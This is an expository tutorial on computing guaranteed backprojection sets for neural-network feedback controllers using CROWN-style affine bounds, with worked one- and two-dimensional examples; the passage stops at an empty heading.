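# Finding states that a neural network controller is guaranteed to bring to a target, using CROWN-style affine bounds

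## The guarantee sought and the sets involved

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network reads the state of a machine at every time step and sets the next control. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, cite legged robots on varied terrain and quadrotors recovering from aggressive manoeuvres as cases where such controllers work and classical ones struggle. But the usual training procedures do not provide the convergence and safety guarantees that classical control theory often can. Reachability analysis recovers some of those guarantees by computing sets of states. Backward reachability analysis computes the states that lead into a target region.

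Before switching on such a controller, an engineer wants to know whether it is certain to bring the system to the target from its current state. Simulation doesn't settle this, because even if runs from ten thousand starting states all succeed, the states in between remain unchecked. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, but that it gives no formal guarantee. If we compute a set of starting states from which the controller is guaranteed to reach the target, the engineer can check whether the current state is in that set. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, suggest making this check before "pressing go" on the system.

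One could also work forward, by computing every state the system could reach from its possible starting states and checking whether they all lie in the target. Most of the literature does this, and it suits problems where the starting states are given. If only the target is given, forward analysis requires proposing starting sets and testing them in turn. It can also fail because of the geometry of the paths. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on exactly where it starts. A single convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) cannot hold both bundles of paths without covering the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis reports a possible collision that never happens. Working back from the obstacle avoids this, because the robot's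 starting region does not overlap the set of states that lead to a collision.

### The loop and its target

The state x is a list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of a cart on a rail. Time runs in discrete steps, and the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + c,

where u is the control, A and B are known matrices and c is a known offset. For the cart, with a one-second step and u an acceleration, the next position is position + velocity + u/2 and the next velocity is velocity + u. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, and both Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues test their methods on it. In the backward part of their work, Everett and colleagues assume no noise and a perfect reading of the state.

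The control is u = π(x), where the policy π is the trained network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function, typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks in this literature are often small. For the double integrator, Everett and colleagues used two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. The weights stay fixed throughout the analysis.

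The target set T contains the states the system should be in after a given number of steps. It is usually a box, where each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. A box is a kind of polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The flat sides of a polytope are called facets. Polytopes are useful because their inequalities can serve as constraints in a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers find the true optimum of an LP quickly, so much of the work in this field goes into keeping every condition on the state and the control linear.

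### Which states lead to the target

Two sets of states need separate names, because one of them depends on the network and the other does not. Write U for the allowed controls, for example all accelerations that the motor can produce. The backreachable set contains the states from which some allowed control reaches the target in one step:

R = { x : Ax + Bu + c lies in T for some u in U }.

The backprojection set contains the states from which the network's own control does so:

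P = { x : Ax + Bπ(x) + c lies in T }.

P is the set the engineer wants. It lies inside R as long as the network respects the control limits. If a network might exceed those limits, Everett and colleagues append a few layers that clip its output.

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the difference. Let the next state be x + u, let the policy be u = −0.5·max(0, x), let the controls range over [−1, 1], and let the target be [−0.5, 0.5]. The backreachable set is [−1.5, 1.5], since a control can move the state by at most 1 in either direction. For the backprojection set, take the two cases of the ReLU in turn:

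- If x ≤ 0, the policy outputs 0 and the state stays where it is. It ends in the target exactly when −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.
- If x > 0, the policy outputs −0.5x and the next state is 0.5x. That lies in the target exactly when x ≤ 1.

So the exact backprojection set is [−0.5, 1].

The state −1 shows why R cannot replace P. A control of +1 would move the system from −1 to 0, in the middle of the target, but the network outputs 0 there, so the system stays at −1 forever. The state 1.2 is also outside P, but only because the system takes two steps to reach the target, moving first to 0.6, just outside it, and then to 0.3. P contains only states from which the system is in the target after exactly one step, so longer horizons need separate sets.

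### Why one cannot run the network backward

The problem would be nearly trivial if the control were an affine function of the state, u = Kx + k. Substituting this into the dynamics gives x′ = (A + BK)x + Bk + c, so requiring x′ to lie in a polytope places a few linear inequalities on x, and nothing has to be inverted. A ReLU network is generally not affine, so the same substitution no longer gives a single set of linear inequalities. Tracing the target back through the layers one by one also fails.

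Inverting the network is difficult partly because ReLU discards information. An output of 0 could have come from any input at or below 0, so that one output corresponds to a half-line of inputs, and the sets soon become unbounded. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, avoids this problem, but the weight matrices can discard information too. The matrix (1 −1) sends every pair of equal numbers to 0, so the pair cannot be recovered from the output. A square matrix that sends some nonzero vector to zero is called singular and has no inverse. A matrix that maps five neurons to one control, as the last layer of the double-integrator network does, has no inverse either. Researchers have designed networks that are invertible by construction and training procedures that favour invertibility. But Rober and colleagues regard dependence on these as a major limitation, and it would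 be one for an engineer who already has a trained network.

In the one-dimensional example, a control of 0 is consistent with every state at or below 0, so inverting the policy alone returns an infinite half-line. The true set stops at −0.5 because the next state depends on x directly as well as through u. Any workable method therefore has to treat the state and the control jointly.

The hand calculation worked because one neuron has only two cases. A ReLU network is affine for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, so one could in principle compute the exact set by treating the patterns separately and taking the union of the resulting polytopes. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, about a million for twenty neurons, even if many of them never occur. More economical encodings exist. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) gives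 a formula for the exact one-step set of a linear system with a feedforward network, using sets described by both continuous and two-valued variables. Rober and colleagues call exact calculation computationally intractable, which, given that formula, is best read as meaning that it takes too much computation, not that it is impossible. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm yet solves for the set directly, in a setting that also allows nonlinear dynamics and disturbances.

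### Every control, or some control

To avoid this problem, the method uses the network only in the forward direction. It picks a box of states, called the relaxation box, and bounds the control that the network can output there. CROWN, an algorithm that works through a network layer by layer, computes an affine lower bound Φx + φ and an affine upper bound Ψx + ψ on the policy. These bounds hold everywhere in the box but may fail outside it. Inside the box, they replace the network with a range of possible controls at each state, which researchers call a relaxed network.

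A range of controls produces a range of next states, and this range may lie wholly inside the target, wholly outside it, or partly in and partly out. So there are two conditions one might impose on a state x in the box:

- Ax + Bu + c lies in T for **every** u between Φx + φ and Ψx + ψ. The states that satisfy this form an inner set, or under-approximation, of P.
- Ax + Bu + c lies in T for **some** u between Φx + φ and Ψx + ψ. The states that satisfy this form an outer set, or over-approximation, of P.

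The network's actual control at x lies between the bounds. If every control between the bounds leads to the target, then the actual one does too, and x belongs to P. If x belongs to P, the actual control leads to the target, so at least one control between the bounds does, and x passes the "some" test. The argument for the inner set works for any relaxation box, though a badly placed box yields fewer states, but the argument for the outer set needs a box that contains all of P, because states outside the box are never tested.

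Over the states [−1.5, 1.5], the example policy outputs controls between −0.75 and 0. These bounds are much cruder than CROWN's, but they are enough to find an inner and an outer set. If nothing else is known about the policy, the next state from x could be anywhere from x − 0.75 to x. All of this range lies in the target [−0.5, 0.5] when x is between 0.25 and 0.5, so the inner set is [0.25, 0.5]. Some of it lies in the target when x is between −0.5 and 1.25, so the outer set is [−0.5, 1.25]. The true set, here [−0.5, 1], always contains the inner set and lies within the outer set.

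The inner set here is correct but only a sixth as long as the true set. At x = 0.9, the bounds allow next states from 0.15 to 0.9, which is too wide a range to guarantee success, although the network moves the system to 0.45 and succeeds. At x = 1.2, they allow next states from 0.45 to 1.2, which is also inconclusive, and the network fails. Constant bounds cannot distinguish these two states because they allow the network to output either extreme of its range at any state. Everett and colleagues reject this treatment in their forward analysis as excessively conservative, since hardly any real network would behave that way. Bounds that vary with the state remove some of this conservatism.

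When the target is a goal, the engineer needs the inner set, because every state in it is guaranteed to reach the target. The states it leaves out only limit where the engineer can start the system. Relying on the outer set would be a mistake because it contains the state 1.2, from which this network misses the target.

Avoiding an obstacle requires the opposite kind of set. If [−0.5, 0.5] were a wall, the engineer would need a set that contains every state that leads into it. The outer set does, so any starting state in the box but outside [−0.5, 1.25] is safe for that step. Using the inner set [0.25, 0.5] would be dangerous because it omits 0.9, from which the system hits the wall. Rober and colleagues object to using the 2021 construction for collision avoidance because an under-approximation may miss some of the states that reach the target, so starting outside it does not guarantee that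 the system avoids a collision.

If the network is known exactly and there is no noise, each state has only one successor, so requiring every successor to lie in the target gives the same set as requiring some successor to. When bounds replace the network, the two sets can differ. The gap between the inner and outer set then measures uncertainty about the controller, and better bounds could narrow it. Disturbances create a gap that better bounds can't close. If wind can push a drone off course, a state has many possible successors even when the network is known exactly. Akinwande and colleagues therefore define two exact sets, the states that *must* reach a region and the states that *may* reach it, and use "must" for goals and "may" for regions to avoid.

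### Where the names come from

The distinction is much older than neural network controllers. In the early 1980s, roboticists wanted to plan assembly motions, such as putting a peg in a hole, for robots with imprecise sensors and motors. *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots* (Lozano-Perez, Mason and Taylor, 1984) proposed a formal approach based on the geometry of the task and explicit estimates of sensing and control error. It centred on the preimage of a goal, the set of positions from which a robot will both reach the goal and recognise that it has arrived. *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty* (Erdmann, 1984), a master's thesis at MIT, showed that preimages in their general form are uncomputable, although the cases that cause this seldom arise in practice. As an alternative, the thesis set recognition aside and computed only the regions from which a motion is certain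 to enter the goal, which it called backprojections. *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty* (Erdmann, 1986) presented the method in a journal. LaValle (2020) credits this work with the first algorithm for computing backprojections.

The "every" condition appears in the simplest case in the thesis. The goal is a horizontal edge and the command is to move straight down, but the actual direction of motion can lie anywhere within a cone around the vertical. The backprojection is a triangle with the edge as its base and its other two sides parallel to the sides of the cone. Every possible motion from a point in the triangle hits the edge, while some motions from a point outside it may miss. Replacing "direction within the cone" with "control between the bounds" gives the inner set.

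LaValle (2020) describes two versions of the same idea in *Backprojections*, a section of the online edition of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*. A *strong* backprojection contains the states from which an action reaches the goal under every possible disturbance, and a *weak* one contains those from which it reaches the goal under at least one. In LaValle's example, the states are whole numbers, the goal is {−1, 0, 1}, and the action adds 2 with an error of at most 1 either way. The weak backprojection is {−4, −3, −2, −1, 0} and the strong one is {−2}. LaValle also points out that one cannot build a strong backprojection by combining those of the individual goal states. In the example, those are all empty because no state is certain to lead to one particular number, yet −2 always leads to a number in the goal. Splitting a target into pieces and computing an inner set for each can lose states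 in the same way.

Everett and colleagues took their terms from this textbook but defined them slightly differently, and usage has not settled since. Akinwande and colleagues call the backprojection set the "backward reachable set", which is easily confused with "backreachable set". LaValle uses "backward reachable set" for the points from which a system can reach a given point. Notation also varies. An overbar on P marks the inner set in the 2021 paper but the outer set in the two 2022 papers by Rober and colleagues, so carrying a formula from one to the other may give the wrong guarantee.

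Everett and colleagues introduced the construction for neural feedback loops in that 2021 paper. They first ignore the network and find a box around the backreachable set. The box also contains the backprojection set, which is a subset of the backreachable set. They then compute affine bounds on the network over this box and keep the polytope of states from which every control between the bounds leads to the target.

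## Choosing a box of states and bounding the controller over it

The affine bounds on the network hold only inside the relaxation box, so the engineer has to choose the box first. If the box leaves out part of the backprojection set, those states can't be recovered later, which is why Everett and colleagues use a box that contains the entire backreachable set.

### A box from the control limits

To find how far the backreachable set extends along one state coordinate, xₖ, solve

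maximise xₖ over x and u, subject to Ax + Bu + c in T and u in U.

Maximising xₖ gives the upper side of the box in that coordinate, and minimising it under the same constraints gives the lower side. The control is a free variable in both problems, so the solver can pair each state with any allowed control that takes it into the target. If the target T and the set of allowed controls U are polytopes, both problems are LPs. Each state coordinate needs two LPs, which makes four for the cart, 12 for a quadrotor with six state variables, and 540 for a 270-state system like the one on which Everett and colleagues tried their forward analysis.

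These LPs don't use the network's weights. Rober and colleagues use the backreachable set for this reason, since it gives them a region over which to bound the network without inverting it. An engineer who retrains the network can keep the same box, but needs to know the control limits, as Akinwande and colleagues point out about methods of this kind. In the one-dimensional example, a controller without limits could bring any state to the target in one step, so the LPs would have no finite answer.

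With the limits in place, the solver finds a maximum of x = 1.5 at u = −1 and a minimum of x = −1.5 at u = 1, so the relaxation box is [−1.5, 1.5]. The box is the same as the backreachable set here because the state has only one coordinate, so both are intervals.

With two coordinates they usually differ. The second worked example uses the cart again, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and next state (x₁ + x₂ + u/2, x₂ + u). The target consists of positions between −2.5 and 2.5 with velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, and the policy is

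u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

This controller is bad because, whenever it acts, it accelerates the cart in the direction the cart is already moving. But the method does not require a good controller, and this one has only two neurons, with weights of 1 and −1, so readers can follow every step by hand.

If the motor can deliver accelerations between −2 and 2, the four LPs give the box [−5, 5] × [−3.5, 3.5]. The upper position limit of 5 comes from a cart with velocity −3.5 and acceleration 2, which moves in one step to position 2.5 and velocity −1.5, a corner of the target. The backreachable set is a slanted hexagon that fills about 59% of the box. From the rest of the box, including the corner (5, 3.5), no allowed control reaches the target in one step.

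Including those extra states generally loosens the bounds on the network, because the bounds have to hold for them too. The network outputs 0 at the origin, but CROWN's bounds there are −4.25 and 4.25 when computed over the large box, well beyond what the motor can deliver. Computed over the smaller box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], they are −1 and 1, so the example uses the smaller box from here on. The result can still be a valid inner set, but it leaves out every state outside that box.

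*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) calls the backreachable box "often excessively conservative" as a region over which to bound the network, and shrinks it step by step, as a later section describes. Its LPs also confine the state to a stated operating region, which matters when A is singular. Moving the state along a direction that A sends to zero doesn't change the next state, so the backreachable set is unbounded and at least one of the LPs has no finite answer unless something else limits the state.

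### Two lines for each neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to certify that no small change to an image alters the class a network assigns to it. If each pixel may change by a small amount, the possible images form a box, so the algorithm applies directly to a box of states. Some papers call the same analysis DeepPoly, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the two as equivalent.

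The weights and biases of a network are affine operations and need no approximation. Only the activation functions do. CROWN replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one that stays above it and one that stays below it, over the range of inputs that the neuron can receive while the state ranges over the box. Write z for the neuron's input and [l, u] for its range (here u is the top of the range, not the control). For a ReLU there are three cases:

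- If l ≥ 0, the neuron always outputs z, and both lines are z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and both lines are 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is λz for some slope λ between 0 and 1.

The lines are exact for a stable neuron, so only unstable neurons make the bounds loose. If every neuron is stable over the box, the upper and lower bounds on the network coincide.

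The chord joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, (l, 0) and (u, u). Any line that stays above the ReLU must pass through or above both points, so no valid upper line is lower than the chord anywhere in the range. No lower line is best across the whole range. With λ = 0 the line is exact for negative inputs but too low by u at the top of the range, while with λ = 1 it is exact for positive inputs but too low by |l| at the bottom. A slope in between is too low on both sides, but by smaller amounts.

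Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area consists of one triangle on each side of zero and equals

½λl² + ½(1 − λ)u².

This expression is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. The rule is therefore to take λ = 1 if u ≥ |l| and λ = 0 otherwise. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. On large ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, the area rule let Zhang and colleagues certify perturbations 19% to 26% larger than those certified with Fast-Lin.

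This choice of λ is still a rule of thumb because it gives equal weight to every input in the neuron's range, even though some of those inputs may occur only at states that cannot reach the target. Later members of the CROWN family tune λ to the specific problem.

### Substituting backward through the layers

The next step combines the lines of the individual neurons into bounds on the whole network. Suppose the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two neurons. For an upper bound, we replace h₁ with its upper line because its weight is positive, and h₂ with its lower line because its weight is negative. *Certified but Private* (2026), which restates the algorithm step by step, explains that multiplying by a negative number flips an inequality. The resulting bound is an affine function of the neurons' inputs. Those inputs are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs,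 so we can repeat the substitution layer by layer until the bound depends only on the state.

In symbols, let the network have m layers. Write hₖ for the outputs of layer k, with h₀ = x, and zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ for the inputs to its neurons. The last layer has no activation function, so its output is the control. To compute the upper bound, start with Γ equal to the last weight matrix and γ equal to the last bias vector, which gives π(x) = Γhₘ₋₁ + γ. Then, for k = m − 1 down to 1:

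1. For each entry of Γ, take the neuron's upper line if the entry is positive or zero and its lower line if the entry is negative. Collect the slopes in a matrix S and the intercepts in a matrix Q, both of the same shape as Γ.
2. Add (Γ ⊙ S)bₖ and the row sums of Γ ⊙ Q to γ.
3. Replace Γ with (Γ ⊙ S)Wₖ.

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. After the last round, Γ multiplies the state itself, so Ψ = Γ and ψ = γ. The same procedure with the choice of lines reversed gives the lower bound Φx + φ. Each substitution preserves the inequality at every state in the box, so both bounds are guaranteed to hold throughout the box. LeCates and Wu note that when a program uses floating-point numbers, as programs do in practice, this guarantee holds only up to rounding error.

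The procedure needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw any lines. In the first layer, a neuron's input is an affine function of the state, and its extremes over a box have a simple formula. If the function is a·x + d and the box runs from x_min to x_max, the minimum is

a⁺·x_min + a⁻·x_max + d,

where a⁺ keeps only the positive coefficients and a⁻ only the negative ones. The maximum swaps x_min and x_max. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use this formula to turn an affine bound into a number. It is the main reason for working with boxes, since a general polytope would need an LP at this point.

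In deeper layers, a neuron's range depends on all the layers before it. CROWN treats the neuron's input as the output of a shorter network, substitutes backward from there, and evaluates the resulting affine bounds over the box. It therefore works through the layers from first to last, with one backward pass for each.

LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, saves some of this work. It first pushes plain intervals through the whole network, which takes little computation and identifies some stable neurons. It then runs backward passes for layers whose inputs depend on unstable neurons. The first layer needs no backward pass because interval arithmetic is exact there. A variant, CROWN-IBP, uses the intervals for all hidden layers and makes only the final backward pass, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds.

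For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the number of operations CROWN needs grows as m²n³. It makes a backward pass for every layer, and each pass multiplies one matrix per layer, which takes about n³ operations per matrix. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core to certify a network with over 10,000 neurons. The double-integrator network of Everett and colleagues has three layers with at most five neurons each, so m²n³ is at most 1,125 and the time for a single box is negligible.

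The α,β-CROWN software that Li and colleagues present accepts a network written in PyTorch and can return the affine bounds directly, so an engineer does not have to program the computation.

### The bounds for the two examples

In the one-dimensional example, the only neuron takes the state as its input, so its range is the relaxation box, l = −1.5 and u = 1.5. The neuron is unstable. Its chord is 1.5(x + 1.5)/3 = 0.5x + 0.75, and its lower line is λx. The output weight is −0.5, which is negative, so the chord supplies the lower bound on the control and the lower line supplies the upper bound:

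−0.25x − 0.375 ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.5λx.

The lower bound equals the network's output at both ends of the box, which is −0.75 at x = 1.5 and 0 at x = −1.5. It is loosest at x = 0, where the bound is −0.375 and the network outputs 0.

Since u and |l| are equal, the area is the same for every λ. The rule of Zhang and colleagues settles the tie in favour of λ = 1, but the ties are only in area. The bounds themselves differ a good deal, as the relaxation gap shows:

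| λ | Upper bound | Gap at x = −1.5 | Gap at x = 0 | Gap at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.25x | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | −0.5x | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |

The average gap over the box is 0.375 in all three rows, but λ controls where the bounds are tight. The best place for them to be tight depends on the target, which CROWN does not use at this stage.

The middle row has the slope that Fast-Lin would choose, and its two bounds are parallel. *BernBRS* (2026), a recent method for backward reachability, also uses parallel bounds on the network and gives an identity for the gap between them. The gap is the sum, over all neurons, of the distance between the neuron's two lines times the size of the coefficient that the backward pass attaches to that neuron. In the example, the chord 0.5x + 0.75 and the lower line 0.5x are 0.75 apart, and the coefficient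 has size 0.5, so the gap is 0.375. An unstable neuron therefore adds little to the gap when its weight on the output is small, but can make the bounds useless when that weight is large.

The bounds fail outside the box. At x = 2, the lower bound is −0.875, but the network outputs −1. The bound fails there because the neuron's input is outside the range over which the chord lies above the ReLU.

The two-dimensional example works in the same way. Over [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the neuron inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and both have the chord 0.5z + 1. There is a tie in area again, and the example takes λ = 0, so both lower lines are 0. The first neuron has an output weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. The upper bound therefore combines the first neuron's chord with the second neuron's lower line:

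π(x) ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − 0 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

The lower bound combines the first neuron's lower line with the second neuron's chord:

π(x) ≥ 0 − (0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.

In the notation of the general method, Ψ = (0.5 0.5), ψ = 1, Φ = (−0.5 0.5) and φ = −1. The network's output equals the upper bound at the corner (1, 1), where both are 2, and the lower bound at (1, −1), where both are −2. The relaxation gap is x₁ + 2, so it grows from 1 on the left edge of the box to 3 on the right edge, regardless of velocity.

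If the network had another layer, we would use these bounds to find the input range of its neurons. The upper bound is at most 2 over the box and the lower bound is at least −2, so a neuron that took this output as its input would have l = −2 and u = 2.

### Comparison with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest alternative to CROWN. It passes the range of each quantity forward through the network without tracking how the quantities depend on the state. In the one-dimensional example, it bounds the control between −0.75 and 0. These are the constant bounds that gave an inner set of [0.25, 0.5] in the previous section. CROWN's lower bound is above −0.75 everywhere in the box except at the right end, and the average gap between the upper and lower bounds falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

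In the two-dimensional example, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2, so the interval for the control is [−2, 2]. This is exactly the policy's range over the box, and CROWN's bounds give the same range when evaluated over the whole box. But CROWN's bounds are 2 apart on average, while the interval bounds are 4 apart at every state. This difference matters because backward reachability depends on which controls go with which states.

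Interval arithmetic can also overestimate the range itself. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons in max(0, x + 2) − max(0, x + 1) are active, so the output is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. It then bounds the difference between 0 and 2, because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Backward substitution cancels x before computing any bounds, so it returns exactly 1.

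The worked example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) has an interval of [−56, 32] for a small network whose true range is [−33, 18.89], so the interval is about 70% wider than the true range. Carrying affine bounds forward from the input is an intermediate option between interval bounds and backward affine bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) compares all three on one example and finds the backward bounds the tightest.

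### Tanh and sigmoid

CROWN only needs two valid lines per neuron, so it also works for activation functions with no straight pieces, such as tanh and sigmoid. Both functions curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones, so the lines depend on which part of the curve the neuron can reach.

If the whole range is positive, the chord between its ends lies below the curve and serves as the lower line, and the tangent at any point of the range serves as the upper line. If the whole range is negative, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If the range includes both signs, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), where σ is the activation function, and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. That point satisfies

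(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d),

which means that the line from the left end to d has the same slope as the curve at d. The equation has no closed solution for tanh or sigmoid, so Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search. If d turns out to lie beyond u, the chord serves as the upper line instead. The lower line mirrors this construction, starting from the right end.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the search gives d ≈ 0.46 and a slope of about 0.82. The upper line is roughly 0.82z + 0.055 and the lower line 0.82z − 0.055, so they are about 0.11 apart, compared with 0.5 at z = 0 for a ReLU on the same range. However, a ReLU can be stable and add no looseness, while a tanh neuron adds some whenever its input can vary. On the largest networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, with six layers of 2,048 neurons, computing the bounds took 18% to 25% longer for tanh than for ReLU.

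### Building in the control limits

The relaxation box relies on the control limits, but a trained network's output can exceed them. A motor with a limit of 1 delivers 1 when the network outputs 1.7, and the analyzed policy has to include this clipping. Otherwise the bounds describe a different system from the one that will run, and the box may not contain the backprojection set.

One could bound the unclipped network and then clip the two bounds. But a clipped line has a bend in it, and the states that satisfy a constraint with a bend may not form a convex set, so an LP can't always handle the constraint. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, found a way around this, which Everett and colleagues adopted. They write the clipping itself as two more ReLU layers at the end of the network. If p is the network's raw output and the limits are u_min and u_max, the added layers compute

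v = max(0, p − u_min),
w = max(0, u_max − u_min − v),
u = u_max − w.

With limits of −1 and 1, a raw output of 1.7 gives v = 2.7, w = 0 and u = 1. A raw output of 0.3 gives v = 1.3, w = 0.7 and u = 0.3. A raw output of −4 gives v = 0, w = 2 and u = −1. The construction handles limits that apply to each control separately. Hu and colleagues leave more complicated limits, such as a cap on the combined effort of several motors, to future work.

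The added layers reproduce the clipping exactly for any single state. But CROWN must also bound the new ReLUs with linear functions, and Everett and colleagues warn that this can loosen the bounds. Whether it does depends on whether the new neurons are stable.

In the one-dimensional example with λ = 0, the bounds put the raw output between −0.75 and 0. The input to the first new neuron is then between 0.25 and 1, and the input to the second is between 1 and 1.75. Both neurons are stable, so the clipping does not loosen the bounds. The same is true in the two-dimensional example, but only just, because the raw output there ranges over the full [−2, 2] that the motor allows.

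To see the drawback, suppose we double the gain of the one-dimensional policy to u = −max(0, x) and keep the limits of −1 and 1 and the box [−1.5, 1.5]. The network's raw output p now exceeds what the motor can deliver whenever x > 1. With λ = 0 for the original neuron, the bounds on p are −0.5x − 0.75 and 0, so the input to the first new neuron, p + 1, ranges from −0.5 to 1. That neuron is unstable and needs its own lower line.

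Everett and colleagues recommend a slope of zero for the lower lines of the added neurons, so that no bound exceeds the control limits. Here, that slope gives a lower bound of −1 at every state. This is within the motor's limit, but the bound no longer depends on the state, so it is no better than an interval. At x = −1.5, where the network outputs 0, the bound was exact before clipping and is now off by 1.

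The area rule would have chosen a slope of 1 here, because 1 is larger than 0.5. The lower bound would then stay at −0.5x − 0.75, which is also valid, so the zero slope is not needed for correctness. The zero slope gives a lower bound of −1, which is looser for x below 0.5 but tighter for x above 0.5, a range that includes every state where the network saturates the motor. At the right end of the box, the bound from the slope of 1 falls to −1.5, a control that the motor can't produce.

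The same loss can affect a network whose output never exceeds the control limits, if CROWN's bounds on the raw output are loose enough to cross them. The loss comes from the linear bounds on the added neurons. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* also adds two ReLU layers to clip the control, but these layers add no conservatism because the method represents every ReLU exactly.

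## Turning the bounds into a polytope of guaranteed states

A state belongs to the inner set if every control between CROWN's bounds leads to the target. Although there are infinitely many such controls, one inequality for each of the target's few facets is enough to check them all. For each facet, one of these controls pushes the next state furthest toward the outside. If that control keeps the next state on the inner side of the facet, all the others do too.

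### The worst control for each facet

Let the target be T = {x : Hx ≤ h}. Row i of H, written Hᵢ, and the number hᵢ describe one facet. For the interval [−0.5, 0.5], H has the rows 1 and −1, and both entries of h are 0.5. The next state is on the inner side of facet i when

HᵢAx + HᵢBu + Hᵢc ≤ hᵢ.

The control appears only in the middle term. HᵢB has one entry for each control, and that entry is the amount by which the left side grows when the control increases by 1. There are three cases:

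- If the entry is positive, the largest control is the worst, so we insert the upper bound Ψx + ψ.
- If it is negative, the smallest control is the worst, so we insert the lower bound Φx + φ.
- If it is zero, the control cannot affect this facet, and we insert nothing.

In the quadrotor model that Everett and colleagues use, tilt and thrust change the velocity within one time step but affect the position only in the next, so the bounds cause no loss at the facets that limit position.

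When there are several controls, the bounds limit each one separately, so the worst case for a facet sets each control to whichever of its bounds is worse for that facet. If HᵢB = (1 −2), the worst case uses the upper bound on the first control and the lower bound on the second.

Write (HB)⁺ for the matrix that keeps only the positive entries of HB and (HB)⁻ for the one that keeps only the negative entries. Inserting the worst controls for all facets at once gives

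HAx + (HB)⁺(Ψx + ψ) + (HB)⁻(Φx + φ) + Hc ≤ h,

and collecting the terms in x gives

[HA + (HB)⁺Ψ + (HB)⁻Φ]x ≤ h − Hc − (HB)⁺ψ − (HB)⁻φ.

These inequalities are linear in the state because the signs in HB are the same at every state. We choose between the two bounds once per facet, and the choice holds throughout the box. Since the bounds may fail outside the box, we also require x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max. Together, these conditions define the polytope. Once the LPs for the relaxation box are done, computing it takes only a few matrix multiplications. (A disturbance would add a worst case of its own to each facet.)

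### The interval in the one-dimensional example

In the one-dimensional example, the next state is x + u and the bounds on the control are −0.25x − 0.375 and −0.5λx. At the right end of the target, HB is 1, so we insert the upper bound:

x − 0.5λx ≤ 0.5, or x ≤ 1/(2 − λ).

At the left end, HB is −1, so we insert the lower bound:

x − 0.25x − 0.375 ≥ −0.5, or x ≥ −1/6.

The lower slope λ therefore moves only the right end of the inner set:

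| Bounds on the network | Inner set | Share of the exact set [−0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [0.25, 0.5] | 17% |
| CROWN, λ = 0 | [−1/6, 1/2] | 44% |
| CROWN, λ = 0.5 | [−1/6, 2/3] | 56% |
| CROWN, λ = 1 | [−1/6, 1] | 78% |

With λ = 1, the right end is exact because the upper bound −0.5x equals the policy for every positive state. The missing states are all on the left. For example, at x = −0.4 the network outputs 0 and the system stays in the target, but the lower bound allows a control of −0.275, which would take the system to −0.675. No choice of λ recovers this state, because the lower bound is the chord, which does not depend on λ.

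A slope of 1 is best for this target but not for every target. If the target were [−1.2, −0.3], the same calculation over the same box would give [−1.1, −0.3] with λ = 0 and only [−1.1, −0.6] with λ = 1, because a slope of 0 makes the upper bound exact for negative states.

Mixing up the signs can break the guarantee. If we set λ = 1 and insert the upper bound at both ends of the original target, we get [−1, 1]. This interval is larger than the correct inner set and includes the state −1, from which the system never reaches the target.

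### The triangle in the two-dimensional example

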